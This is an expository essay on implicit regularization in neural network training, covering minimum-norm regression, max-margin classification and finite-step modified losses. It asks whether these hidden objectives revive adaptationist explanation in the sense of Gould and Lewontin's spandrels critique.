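# Implicit regularization as a hidden objective, and whether it restores adaptationist explanation of neural networks

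## Why low loss leaves the outcome unexplained, and what an adaptationist explanation claims

Implicit regularization, or implicit bias, is the tendency of a neural network's training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others even though the stated goal of training does not distinguish between them. For several simple kinds of model, mathematicians have proved that the solution reached also minimizes a hidden objective, a second quantity that no designer put into the goal, such as the overall size of the model's parameters. If an outcome is the best by some measure, does that explain why it came about? Biologists and philosophers have long argued over this question about organisms, and hidden objectives raise it for neural networks.

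### Many solutions with the same loss

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called its weights. To train one, a designer collects examples that pair inputs with the desired outputs and chooses a loss, a number that measures the network's error on those examples. A computer then carries out gradient descent, repeatedly calculating the direction in which a small change in the weights would lower the loss fastest and taking a small step that way. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L(w) is the loss, η is the step size, and the gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction of steepest increase. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, an idealized version in which the steps are infinitely small and the weights follow a smooth curve.

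Large networks usually have more weights than they need to fit their training examples, so many settings of the weights, called zero-loss solutions, bring the loss to zero. For example, suppose a network multiplies its two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its only training example has inputs (1, 1) and desired output 2, and the loss is the squared error, (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Every pair of weights that sums to 2 has zero loss, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). These three solutions give the same output on the training example, but for the inputs (1, 0), which are not in the training data, they give 1, 2 and 5.

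Training minimizes this network's loss, which explains why the weights end up adding to 2. It does not explain why they end at (1, 1) rather than (5, −3), since the loss is the same at both. To explain that, we have to follow the training procedure. The loss always has the same slope in w₁ and w₂, so gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts at every step. Starting from (0, 0), with small enough steps, it moves along the diagonal and stops at (1, 1). Starting from (4, 0), it stops at (3, −1). Both times it reaches the zero-loss solution nearest to the start, and when the start is zero, that is also the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

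A designer who wanted small weights could have added a penalty on their size to the loss, which is called explicit regularization. The toy case has no such penalty, yet training from zero reaches the solution that a vanishingly small one would have produced. The sum of the squared weights is therefore a hidden objective, a function that is absent from the loss but that the outcome of training minimizes.

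### Gould and Lewontin's charge

Evolutionary biology has a long-running argument about explanations by optimality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, elements of both sides go back to the nineteenth century, but most later discussion starts from *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, a 1979 polemic by the evolutionary biologists Gould and Lewontin. They attacked the "adaptationist programme", the habit of treating natural selection as so powerful, and so little limited, that it directly produces nearly every feature of an organism.

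Gould and Lewontin described the adaptationist programme as a two-step procedure. The biologist first splits the organism into traits and explains each as a structure that selection has optimally designed for some function. Gould and Lewontin objected even to the splitting. The human chin, for example, results from an interaction between two growth fields of the jaw, and a biologist who treats it as a separate thing gets its evolutionary origin backwards. Second, when a part turns out to be less than optimal, the biologist invokes trade-offs, claiming that the part contributes to the best possible compromise for the whole organism. Because this treats failures of optimality as further evidence for it, they named the programme after Dr. Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes everything exists for the best.

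Gould and Lewontin mainly complained about how adaptive explanations were tested. The biologist Barash had placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy and, to a lesser degree, their own mates, most strongly the first time. Barash concluded that males guard against cuckoldry while it is still possible. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that he had not tested whether the males simply recognized the dummy by the second visit. When Morton and colleagues repeated the work with a closely related species, they found no such aggression toward mates. They suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in that species, so males could not be choosy. Researchers had then explained both aggression toward mates and its absence as adaptive. Such cases illustrate this habit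 of explanation but cannot show how common it was, and Gould and Lewontin themselves regarded selection as the most important mechanism of evolution.

Gould and Lewontin use the spandrel to illustrate what the adaptationist programme leaves out. When a builder rests a dome on rounded arches that meet at right angles, tapering triangular spaces appear between the arches. In St. Mark's Cathedral in Venice, mosaicists filled each of these spaces with an evangelist above and a man pouring water from a pitcher below. The spaces were unavoidable once the builders had chosen a dome on arches, though the mosaics fit them so well that one could mistake the design for the reason they exist. A trait can likewise be a by-product that exists because of how the whole organism is built, whatever use it later acquires. Gould and Lewontin therefore distinguish a trait's current utility from the reason for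 its origin. *Tyrannosaurus* may well have used its tiny front legs for something, but that use would not explain why they shrank from the longer front legs of its ancestors.

Gould and Lewontin also listed alternatives to direct adaptation, one of which closely resembles the case of the zero-loss solutions. Sometimes selection produces one of several adaptations that would have served equally well, and selection doesn't explain why that one arose. Populations of the land snail *Cerion* on rocky, windy coasts of the Bahamas almost always have white, thick, squat shells, for ordinary adaptive reasons. The snails reach this form by at least two developmental routes to whiteness, two to thickness and three to squatness, and all twelve combinations occur. Gould and Lewontin doubted that it would be fruitful to ask why different islands have different combinations, if the question is about "optimal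 design rather than historical contingency". On each island, the first steps toward the form happened to go in one direction. Similarly, the toy network's starting point determined which of the perfect fits training reached.

### Three claims, or one

Critics and defenders of adaptationism often talked past one another. The philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, traced much of the confusion to the use of one name for three separate claims. Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is powerful and ubiquitous and that few constraints limit the variation it works on, so one can largely predict and explain the outcome of evolution by attending to selection alone. Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms and their fit to their surroundings are the central facts biology has to explain, and that selection explains them. Methodological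 adaptationism is the advice that researchers should begin by looking for adaptation and good design.

None of the three implies another. Godfrey-Smith conjectured that Richard Dawkins holds the explanatory claim without the empirical one. If selection accounted for only 1% of genetic change at the molecular level, Dawkins could reply that this 1% produces eyes and wings. A researcher who doubts that selection is all-powerful might still follow the methodological advice, because a measured departure from the optimum can reveal another factor at work. To test the empirical claim, Godfrey-Smith proposed checking whether, in most cases, a model built on selection fits the data better than any equally complex model built on something else, such as random drift or the laws of growth.

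Novick (2026), in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, accepts that the claims are logically independent but denies that anyone can justify them independently. "Why did trait T evolve?" is short for "Why T rather than something else?", and the answer depends on the something else. Selection can explain why T evolved rather than the other variants present in the population, but not why T evolved rather than a variant that the organism's development could never have generated. An empirical adaptationist can then stop at the modest claim that selection answers questions of the first kind, which even a structuralist (a biologist who puts patterns of growth and form first) could accept, or insist that those are the questions that count, which is explanatory adaptationism. Novick runs the same argument against the methodological version, since a method for finding adaptations is the best starting point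 for biology only if adaptation is what biologists should ask about first.

The strength of this argument depends on Novick's openly stated premise that no thesis a structuralist could accept deserves to be called adaptationism. Someone who rejects the premise can accept the modest empirical thesis and still call it adaptationism. But the analysis of why-questions does not depend on the label, and it applies to training with little change.

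### The parts of an optimality model

Biologists use models to make claims of optimality precise, and the philosopher Rice (2012) works through a standard example in *Optimality Explanations*. Male dung flies copulate for 36 minutes on average, and the biologist G. A. Parker asked why. Females mate with several males, and longer copulation lets a male fertilize more eggs, but with diminishing returns, and it leaves him less time to search for other females. Parker found that searching for a mate and guarding her afterwards take 156 minutes on average. If g(c) is the number of eggs a male fertilizes in c minutes of copulation, the best duration maximizes g(c)/(156 + c), the rate of fertilization over the whole cycle. For the curve g that Parker measured, this duration is 41 minutes.

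Such a model needs a set of options (here, the possible durations), a quantity to be maximized (the rate of fertilization), and constraints (among them the 156 minutes and the diminishing returns). The biologist Alan Grafen, whose account Novick discusses, includes similar components in his "optimization program": an instrument (the variable that someone or something sets), a constraint set of permitted values, and a maximand.

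These parts are enough to calculate an optimum, but not to explain the fly's behavior. As Rice stresses, the explanation also requires the assumption that natural selection optimizes the chosen quantity. The explanation therefore has a fourth part, a process that does the maximizing. Parker's model secures this part through idealizations. It assumes an infinite population (which rules out drift), random mating, and offspring that copy their parents' strategy exactly. The close match between the predicted 41 minutes and the observed 36 doesn't establish that such a process was at work. Rice argues that accurate prediction is probably necessary for an adequate explanation but never sufficient, because a model can yield the right number without representing what produced it.

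A biologist can use such a model without believing that selection is the only cause that matters. In *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, Angela Potochnik tries to separate optimality modeling from adaptationism altogether. If the two can be separated, a model can correctly identify something as an optimum without settling whether it is an adaptation.

### From fitness to loss

The philosophers who drew these distinctions were writing about organisms, so applying them to training is a reconstruction. Loss takes the place of fitness, except that training lowers loss while selection raises fitness. Training suits an optimality model better than biology does in one respect, because a biologist has to infer what selection favored, while a network's designer has written down the loss and chosen a procedure that lowers it. It fits worse in another respect, because selection sorts a population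 of competing variants, while gradient descent changes a single network step by step according to the local slope.

The toy network ended at (1, 1) rather than at its starting point (0, 0) because the loss is lower at (1, 1), and gradient descent lowers the loss. But a model based only on the loss can't explain why the network ended at (1, 1) rather than at (5, −3), because the loss is the same at both points. The proposal is that a hidden objective breaks this tie by supplying a second optimality model inside the first.

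| | Dung flies | Training, loss only | Training, with a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | durations of copulation | settings of the weights | settings of the weights |
| Quantity | rate of fertilization, as high as possible | loss, as low as possible | for example the sum of squared weights, as low as possible |
| Constraints | 156 minutes of search and guarding; diminishing returns | the network's architecture | the architecture, and zero loss |
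| Process | natural selection | gradient descent | gradient descent, if it does minimize this quantity |
| Result | 41 minutes | a tie between many solutions | in the toy case, one solution |

The dispute is over the conditional in the last column. Gould and Lewontin's worry about stories that cannot fail applies even more strongly here, because every outcome minimizes some function, such as the distance from that outcome. It is therefore easy to find, after training, a function that the trained weights minimize. Godfrey-Smith's contest suggests a stricter standard, under which the hidden objective has to predict where training ends at least as well as an equally complex description of something else, such as the starting point and the path.

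There are three answers to the proposal that a hidden objective restores adaptationist explanation. The first is that it does, because training reaches the solution that, among those that fit the data, is best by a definite further measure. The network can then be explained as optimal for a richer objective than the one the designer wrote down. The second is that the hidden objective is a compact redescription of the training dynamics, which fully explain the outcome. The third is that the optimum is real but isn't an adaptation. On this view, small weights are a by-product of the starting point and of how the weights determine the function, much as the triangular spandrels of St. Mark's are a by-product of mounting a dome on arches.

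## The case for a hidden objective: smallest weights and widest margin

The case for explaining training by a hidden objective rests on theorems about linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results, as the toy network did. One theorem covers regression, where the model predicts a number, and the hidden objective is to minimize the size of the weights. The other covers classification, where the model sorts inputs into two classes, and the hidden objective is to maximize the margin, the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example.

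### Regression: the nearest solution

Suppose a linear model with weights w has more weights than training examples. Let its output on an input x be w·x, and call the training inputs x₁, …, x_N and the desired outputs y₁, …, y_N. With squared error, the nth example adds (w·xₙ − yₙ)² to the loss and 2(w·xₙ − yₙ)xₙ to the gradient, which is its input vector multiplied by twice its error. Each update is therefore a sum of multiples of the input vectors. The set of all such sums is called the span of the data. However long training runs, the weights equal their starting values w₀ plus a vector in that span.

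Suppose training ends at a zero-loss solution w\*, and let v be any other zero-loss solution. Both give the same output on each training example, so (v − w\*)·xₙ = 0 for every n. The difference between them is perpendicular to every input vector and hence to every sum of multiples of them, including w\* − w₀. The points w₀, w\* and v thus form a triangle with a right angle at w\*, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

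|v − w₀|² = |w\* − w₀|² + |v − w\*|².

So v is farther from the start than w\* is. Gradient descent ends at the zero-loss solution nearest its starting point. If it starts from zero, that is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

For a single training example with inputs (1, 2) and desired output 5, the loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Every update is a multiple of (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), the weights move along the line through (1, 2) and stop at (1, 2), where the loss is zero. The sum of squares there is 5, compared with 6.25 for the solution (0, 2.5) and 25 for (5, 0). Starting from (3, 0), the output is 3, so it must rise by 2. Moving the weights by a·(1, 2) raises the output by 5a, so a = 0.4 and training ends at (3.4, 0.8). The solution (1, 2) still has smaller weights, but it is 2.83 from this start, while (3.4, 0.8) is only 0.89 away.

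Starting from (0, 0), the weights settle at (1, 2) with any step size below 0.2. A step size of 0.05 halves the error at each step, and 0.1 reaches (1, 2) in one step. With 0.15 the weights overshoot and swing back and forth, but the swings shrink. At 0.2 or more the weights never settle. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that the step size also doesn't affect the final weights for any loss that reaches its minimum at exactly one output value, or when each step uses only a random subset of the examples. If training starts from zero, the same holds with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one. The proof needs only that every update lies in the span of the data and that the loss reaches zero.

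The span argument also gives a way to find the endpoint without training. From a zero start, the final weights are a sum α₁x₁ + … + α_N x_N. Requiring this sum to fit all N examples gives N linear equations for the N coefficients, and these involve the inputs only through their dot products. In the example there is one equation, 5α = 5, so α = 1 and the weights are (1, 2). *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) derives these equations and solves a system of this kind for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Solving it took under three minutes on a 24-core workstation, and the resulting classifier misclassified 1.2% of the test images.

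The designer can add an explicit penalty, λ times the sum of squared weights. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that for small λ, gradient descent then ends very close to the smallest-weight solution from any start. With λ = 0.01, the example ends at about (0.998, 1.996) whether it starts from (0, 0) or (3, 0). Without the penalty, the final weights depend on the start. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) notes that gradient descent started outside the span of the data can never reach the smallest-weight solution. So in general, the hidden objective in regression is distance from the start, and minimizing it gives the smallest-weight solution when training starts at zero or elsewhere in the span.

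### Classification: the widest margin

In classification, each example has a label, +1 or −1, and the model's prediction is the sign of w·x. If we multiply each input vector by its label, a correct prediction means a positive score w·x, and we can drop the labels. A dataset is linearly separable if some weights make every score positive.

Designers usually train classifiers on the logistic loss, which adds log(1 + e⁻ˢ) for an example with score s. This term falls toward zero as the score rises but never reaches it. Once all the scores are positive, doubling the weights doubles every score and lowers the loss without changing any prediction. No finite weights have zero loss, and gradient descent makes the weights larger without limit, so there is no smallest zero-loss solution. But the direction of the weights alone determines every prediction, and many directions may separate the same data,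 so we can still ask which direction the weights point in.

An example's distance from the decision boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, w·x/|w|. If we scale the weights so that the lowest score is exactly 1, the margin is 1/|w|. The direction with the widest margin therefore comes from the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1:

minimize |w|² subject to w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every n.

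Call the solution ŵ. A support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, solves this problem deliberately. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that plain gradient descent on the logistic loss heads for the same direction, although neither the size of the weights nor the margin constraint appears in the loss. For every linearly separable dataset, every starting point and every sufficiently small fixed step size, the weights after t steps are

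w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t and, for almost all datasets, stays bounded. The first term eventually dwarfs the second, so the direction of w(t) tends to the direction of ŵ.

This happens because, when scores are large, the logistic loss is almost exactly e⁻ˢ, and each example pulls the weights toward its own input vector with a strength proportional to e⁻ˢ. Suppose one example has a score of 1 and another a score of 2, and training makes the weights ten times longer. The scores become 10 and 20, and the first example now pulls about 22,000 times as hard as the second. In the end only the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, contribute to the gradient. Because the weights grow without limit, their starting values become negligible, and their direction ends up as a sum of non-negative multiples of the support vectors. That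 is the mathematical condition for solving the minimization problem above. This sketch assumes that the direction settles, which the full proof establishes.

A case with two examples can be followed exactly. Let the label-signed inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 2), and use the exponential loss e⁻ˢ, so the total loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂). Under gradient flow, w₁ grows at the rate e^(−w₁) and w₂ at the rate 2e^(−2w₂). Starting from zero, the solutions are

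w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t).

The max-margin problem requires w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1, so its solution is ŵ = (1, 0.5), with a ratio w₂/w₁ of 0.5.

| Time t | Loss | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 4.62 | 3.00 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.000125 | 9.21 | 5.30 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 13.82 | 7.60 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
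| limit | 0 | unbounded | unbounded | 0.50 | 0.89 |

At first, the example (0, 2) contributes the larger gradient because its input vector is longer, so w₂ grows faster than w₁. Its score soon exceeds the other example's, its gradient shrinks, and w₁ catches up. If training starts from (0, 3) instead, w₂ becomes ½ log(e⁶ + 4t), and by t = 1,000,000 the ratio is again 0.55. The effect of the starting point fades here, whereas in the regression example, starting from (3, 0) permanently changed the answer.

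### How slowly the margin widens

The ratio in the example exceeds 0.5 by about 0.69/log t, so it would not reach 0.51 until t is roughly 10³⁰. Soudry and colleagues proved that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but that for almost every dataset the gap between the weights' direction and the max-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, as does the margin's shortfall from its maximum. They also constructed examples showing that gradient descent with a small fixed step size cannot generally do better.

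They predicted from this that a model can keep improving long after it classifies every training example correctly, because its boundary is still moving. Its loss on new data can rise at the same time, because growing weights make the score of any misclassified new example more negative. They illustrated this with a convolutional network (a type suited to images) trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, its loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The pattern fits the theory, but the network was not linear, and most of the improvement came before its training error reached zero. By the 400th pass, when training error was 0.07%, held-out error was already 9.1%.

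The weights can get close to the max-margin direction quickly even if they converge to it slowly. In the two-example case, they point within 6.5 degrees of it at t = 100. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, found the same in simulations, where the direction came close to its limit while the length of the weights was still growing. Bao also proved that, with the exponential loss, the weights roughly align with the max-margin direction much sooner than the logarithmic rate suggests. However, if no input is longer than 1 and the dataset's margin is 0.25, this guarantee only places the weights within roughly 60 degrees of that direction.

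### Where the margin theorem holds

The original theorem requires small steps, though designers often use steps large enough to make the loss oscillate. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that for the logistic loss, gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction with any constant step size, even when the loss oscillates. Their proof requires the support vectors to span the data, a condition they suspect is unnecessary. With the exponential loss, large steps can make training diverge.

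The shape of the loss matters more than the step size. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) showed that gradient descent reaches the max-margin direction for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of the score, including the logistic loss, but need not do so when the tail falls as a power of the score. With the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once a score is high enough, training usually stops at a finite point that depends on where it started. Within the family that works, exponential tails give the fastest convergence at a fixed step size. Nacson and colleagues made convergence much faster by enlarging the steps as the gradient shrank, which cut the shortfall in the margin to the order of log t/√t after t steps.

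The theorem also concerns boundaries that pass through the origin. A designer can allow other boundaries by adding an input that always equals 1, whose weight acts as an intercept. Soudry and colleagues pointed out that training then keeps the intercept small, like any other weight, so the result differs from the ordinary support vector machine, which does not penalize a large intercept.

### Training as a two-stage problem

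Both results fit one formula, which Vardi (2022), in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, presents as what theorists would ideally like to find for any network. It is a function R such that, whenever gradient flow ends at a zero-loss solution, that solution solves

minimize R(w) subject to L(w) = 0.

For linear regression, R(w) is the distance |w − w₀|. In classification, the logistic loss never reaches zero, so the constraint becomes a score of at least 1 on every example, and R(w) is the length of w. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, the widest margin plays the same role in classification as the smallest norm does in regression, because it picks one predictor out of infinitely many that make no training errors.

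On this reading, training has two objectives in order of priority. It makes the loss as low as possible and, among the solutions that tie, makes a second quantity as low as possible. This order of priority need not be an order in time. In the regression example started from zero, the sum of squared weights rises from 0 to 5 during training without ever falling, and 5 is the minimum only among the zero-loss solutions. In classification the two orders roughly agree, since the model usually separates the data early and then turns slowly toward the widest margin.

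### The argument for vindication

Someone who holds that hidden objectives restore adaptationist explanation can argue that these objectives were not invented to suit the outcome, since mathematicians had defined the smallest norm and the widest margin long before anyone asked where gradient descent ends up. The theorems apply to whole classes of datasets, and their claims could have been false. We can also use them to predict what would happen if the data were different. If the desired output in the regression example were 10, training from zero would end at (2, 4). If we add a third example, (3, 3), to the classification problem, the limiting direction doesn't change, because ŵ = (1, 0.5) already gives the new example a score of 4.5. If we replace (1, 0) with (0.5, 0), then ŵ becomes (2, 0.5) and the limiting ratio falls to 0.25.

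A hidden objective also lets us predict where training ends without knowing the path. In regression, we can find the endpoint from the data and the starting point by solving a system of linear equations. In classification, we can find the limiting direction from the data alone. A description of the path needs the starting point, the step size, the number of steps and, when training uses random subsets, the order of the examples. The optimality model does well in Godfrey-Smith's contest because it fits the endpoint of linear training exactly and uses less information than its rival. It also shows that other runs would have ended in the same place, which the history of a single run leaves out. Similarly, we can explain why a marble is at the bottom of a bowl by describing the bowl, whereas tracing the marble's route would wrongly suggest that another route would have led somewhere else.

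Gradient descent reaches the same solution across a broad range of step sizes, for both squared and logistic loss. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023) describes it as the only first-order method (one that uses only the slope of the loss) known to do this for both losses. The robustness is therefore a property of a particular procedure, and other optimizers can favour other solutions.

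The theorems also answer Rice's objection to inferring an explanation from an accurate prediction. Parker's dung-fly model predicted well but relied on the assumption that natural selection maximized the rate of fertilization. For linear models, there is no need to assume that training ends at the optimum, because the proofs derive this from the update rule. When training falls short of the optimum, the theory predicts by how much. In the two-example case, the ratio is still 10% above its optimal value at t = 1,000,000, and the formula for the remainder explains why.

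So far this is only an optimality explanation. To make it adaptationist, the vindicator has to show that the optimized quantity is good for something, and learning theory suggests one possible benefit, lower error on new examples. With a wide margin, a new input can differ somewhat from the training examples and still fall on the correct side of the boundary. For the perceptron, an early linear classifier, a classical bound limits the expected error on a new example to about (D/γ)²/n, where D is the length of the longest input, γ the margin and n the number of training examples. With D = 1, n = 1,000 and a margin of 0.1, the bound is 10%. Halving the margin raises it to 40%. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, proves a nearly identical bound for the smallest-norm solution in regression. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) explains that if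 training can end only at solutions with a small norm or a wide margin, the possible outcomes form a much smaller set than the predictors the model can represent, and theorists can prove tighter bounds for a smaller set.

Vardi uses the margin theorem this way. When inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples, infinitely many directions may classify the training data correctly, and some of them do badly on new data. Gradient flow converges to the max-margin direction, and the bounds then imply that this direction does well on new data. The vindicator can therefore say that training selects, from the rules that fit the training data, the one with the widest margin, and that this margin is why the rule works on new inputs.

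The evidence that small norms explain good performance is mixed. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* points out that it is easy to construct perfect fits that fail on new data, for instance by also forcing the model to fit random labels on the test images, and that these fits have much larger norms than the smallest-norm solution. That supports the vindicator. But the same paper found that processing the MNIST images with a wavelet transform, which picks out edges and textures, raised the norm of the smallest-norm solution from about 220 to 390 while halving its test error. It concluded that the norm is "only a very small piece of the generalization story". This comparison does not refute the two-stage reading, which ranks solutions to one problem, because the wavelet transform changes the problem. It does mean that a small norm can't be the general reason why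 one model predicts better than another. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* goes further and doubts that implicit regularization is the basis of deep networks' performance.

### What the theorists claim

Theorists often describe gradient descent as minimizing a second quantity besides the training loss. Vardi writes of gradient methods "implicitly minimizing a certain measure of the network's complexity". The thesis *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) attributes good performance on natural data to a match between the data's complexity and a complexity measure "implicitly minimized during training". In the lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), the task is to find, for a given algorithm, "the potential that is being implicitly minimized". In *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019), gradient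 descent "automatically finds" the solution of least norm.

Their claims about networks in general are more cautious than this language might suggest. Vardi presents the link between implicit bias and performance as something researchers believe, and says that understanding of nonlinear networks in regression is very limited. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* says that explaining the agreement between data and complexity measure mathematically is a major open problem. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), which studies models that multiply weight matrices together, reports that gradient descent "prefers" solutions with a small nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size. Its argument that gradient descent reaches the exact minimum applies only when the steps are very small and the starting weights approach zero.

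The argument for vindication is thus a reconstruction from these theorists' results. They prove where training ends and argue that this endpoint is good. The vindicator has to add that training ends there because the endpoint is good, a premise that none of the proofs uses. The regression proof relies on the span of the data and the classification proof on the tail of the loss, and both would still hold if wide margins were useless on new data.

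## The case extended: finite steps and noise as extra terms in the loss

The theorems about smallest weights and widest margins cover linear models, and their proofs rely on features that deep networks lack. Other results start from the training procedure. Real training takes finite steps, often computed from a random portion of the data, so it departs from gradient flow on the loss. Theorists have shown that it stays closer to gradient flow on a modified loss, which adds a correction term to the original. The derivation assumes little about the model beyond smoothness, so it also covers deep networks. If the correction term broke ties between zero-loss solutions, the vindicator would have a hidden objective for almost any network.

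### The correction for finite steps

Let h be the step size. Gradient descent moves the weights in a straight line from w to w − h∇L. Gradient flow starts in the same direction but turns as the gradient changes along the way. How the gradient changes depends on H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. After a time h, the flow reaches

w − h∇L + (h²/2)H∇L,

apart from an error of order h³. One step of gradient descent therefore misses the flow by about (h²/2)H∇L.

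Numerical analysts study such mismatches by backward error analysis. They look for a different flow that the computed steps follow more closely than the intended one. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, applied this method to gradient descent. Suppose the different flow moves the weights at the rate −∇L + hf, where f is a correction still to be found. After a time h it reaches

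w − h∇L + h²f + (h²/2)H∇L,

again with an error of order h³. For this to match the gradient descent step, the two terms in h² have to cancel, so f = −½H∇L. Since the gradient of |∇L|² is 2H∇L, f equals −¼ times the gradient of |∇L|². The corrected flow is therefore gradient flow on the modified loss

L + (h/4)|∇L|².

Barrett and Dherin call this effect implicit gradient regularization, because the added term penalizes steep regions of the loss surface even though no designer put it there. A single step of gradient descent with step size h differs from gradient flow on the original loss by order h², and from gradient flow on the modified loss by order h³.

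We can check this exactly for a single weight with loss ½λw², where λ is now the curvature (the second derivative of the loss). The gradient is λw, so the penalty is (h/4)λ²w², and the modified loss is the original loss multiplied by 1 + hλ/2. The table gives the factor by which each process multiplies the weight over one step.

| hλ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Flow on the modified loss |
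|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9512 | 0.9500 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9048 | 0.9003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6065 | 0.5353 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.2231 | 0.0724 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.0821 | 0.0036 |

At hλ = 0.1, the correction cuts the error from 0.0048 to 0.0003. Halving the step divides the uncorrected error by about four and the corrected error by about eight, as expected for errors of order h² and h³. In the last two rows, gradient descent steps past the minimum, and with hλ = 2.5 it lands farther away than it started. Neither flow can cross the minimum, so both wrongly predict a smooth approach to it.

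### A penalty that vanishes at zero loss

To see what the penalty does when there are many zero-loss solutions, Barrett and Dherin used a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. With one training example whose input and desired output are both 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², and every point on the curve ab = 1 has zero loss. Writing e for the error ab − 1, the gradient is (eb, ea), its squared length is e²(a² + b²), and the modified loss is

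L · (1 + (h/2)(a² + b²)).

Gradient flow on the original loss never changes the difference a² − b². A step of gradient descent multiplies it by exactly 1 − h²e². Over the same time, flow on the modified loss multiplies it by roughly exp(−h²e²), which is nearly the same factor when h is small. Finite steps therefore make the weights more equal, and on the curve ab = 1, more equal weights have a smaller sum of squares. Starting from (2, 0), gradient flow ends at about (2.06, 0.49), where the sum of squares is 4.47. Gradient descent ends at a sum of 4.32 with a step size of 0.2, and 3.65 with a step size of 0.4.

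On the zero-loss curve of this model, a² + b² is also the largest curvature of the loss. Larger steps therefore reach flatter solutions, around which the loss rises more slowly. Barrett and Dherin found that larger steps also led to flatter regions, and to lower test error, in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They argue that a small, local bias toward shallow slopes builds up during training and steers it toward flat minima. They concede that this would not happen on some specially constructed loss surfaces, such as one whose minima are all equally flat.

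But the penalty cannot favor one zero-loss solution over another. The modified loss is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, including at (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). This holds in general because the gradient, and therefore the penalty, is zero wherever the loss is at its minimum. Barrett and Dherin state that the modified and original losses share their global minima. If we use the penalty as R, the quantity to be minimized among zero-loss solutions in Vardi's formula, every zero-loss solution minimizes it.

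Training with larger steps reached smaller weights because a² − b² shrank while some error remained. How much it shrank depended on the starting point and on how quickly the error disappeared. If training starts at (10, 0.1), it stays there with any step size, although flatter solutions are available. So for a smooth loss and small steps, the modified loss describes the direction of training well, but it doesn't supply the second stage of the vindicator's two-stage problem. In linear regression, the penalty does not affect the endpoint, because its gradient lies in the span of the data.

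### The next order

Barrett and Dherin's correction is only the first in a series. The next one appears in Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*. It adds to the flow the vector

−h²[(1/3)H²∇L + (1/12)∇³L(∇L, ∇L)],

where ∇³L(∇L, ∇L) is the vector obtained by applying the loss's third derivatives to the gradient twice. With this correction the one-step error falls to order h⁴.

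In the one-weight example with hλ = 0.1, the multiplier of the corrected flow improves from 0.90032 to 0.90002. For any quadratic loss, the new correction is again the gradient of some function, so we can include it in the modified loss.

For other losses this generally fails. A vector with components F_a and F_b, each depending on a and b, can be the gradient of a function only if the derivative of F_a with respect to b equals the derivative of F_b with respect to a. Both would be the same mixed second derivative of that function. For the loss ½(ab − 1)², a direct calculation on the expression in brackets gives

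∂F_b/∂a − ∂F_a/∂b = (ab − 1)(a⁴ − b⁴)/3.

At (2, 0) the two derivatives are −27 and about −21.7. They agree only where the loss is zero or the two weights are equal in size. So even for this two-weight model, no function added to the loss reproduces gradient descent to second order in h.

Rosca and colleagues build what they call the principal flow from the terms, at every order, that involve only first and second derivatives. They note that this flow is not always the gradient of a real-valued loss. On a one-weight quadratic it reproduces gradient descent exactly, including the sign changes in the last two rows of the table. Those sign changes require complex numbers, because the flow contains the logarithm of 1 − hλ, which is negative in those rows.

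The failure at second order matters little when the steps are small, because the terms in h² are then much smaller than the penalty. But it limits what the vindicator can claim, since gradient descent on a general network minimizes a modified loss only approximately, and when more terms are included there is no longer a loss that it minimizes. More terms also wouldn't distinguish between zero-loss solutions, because each correction contains the gradient as a factor and so vanishes at all of them.

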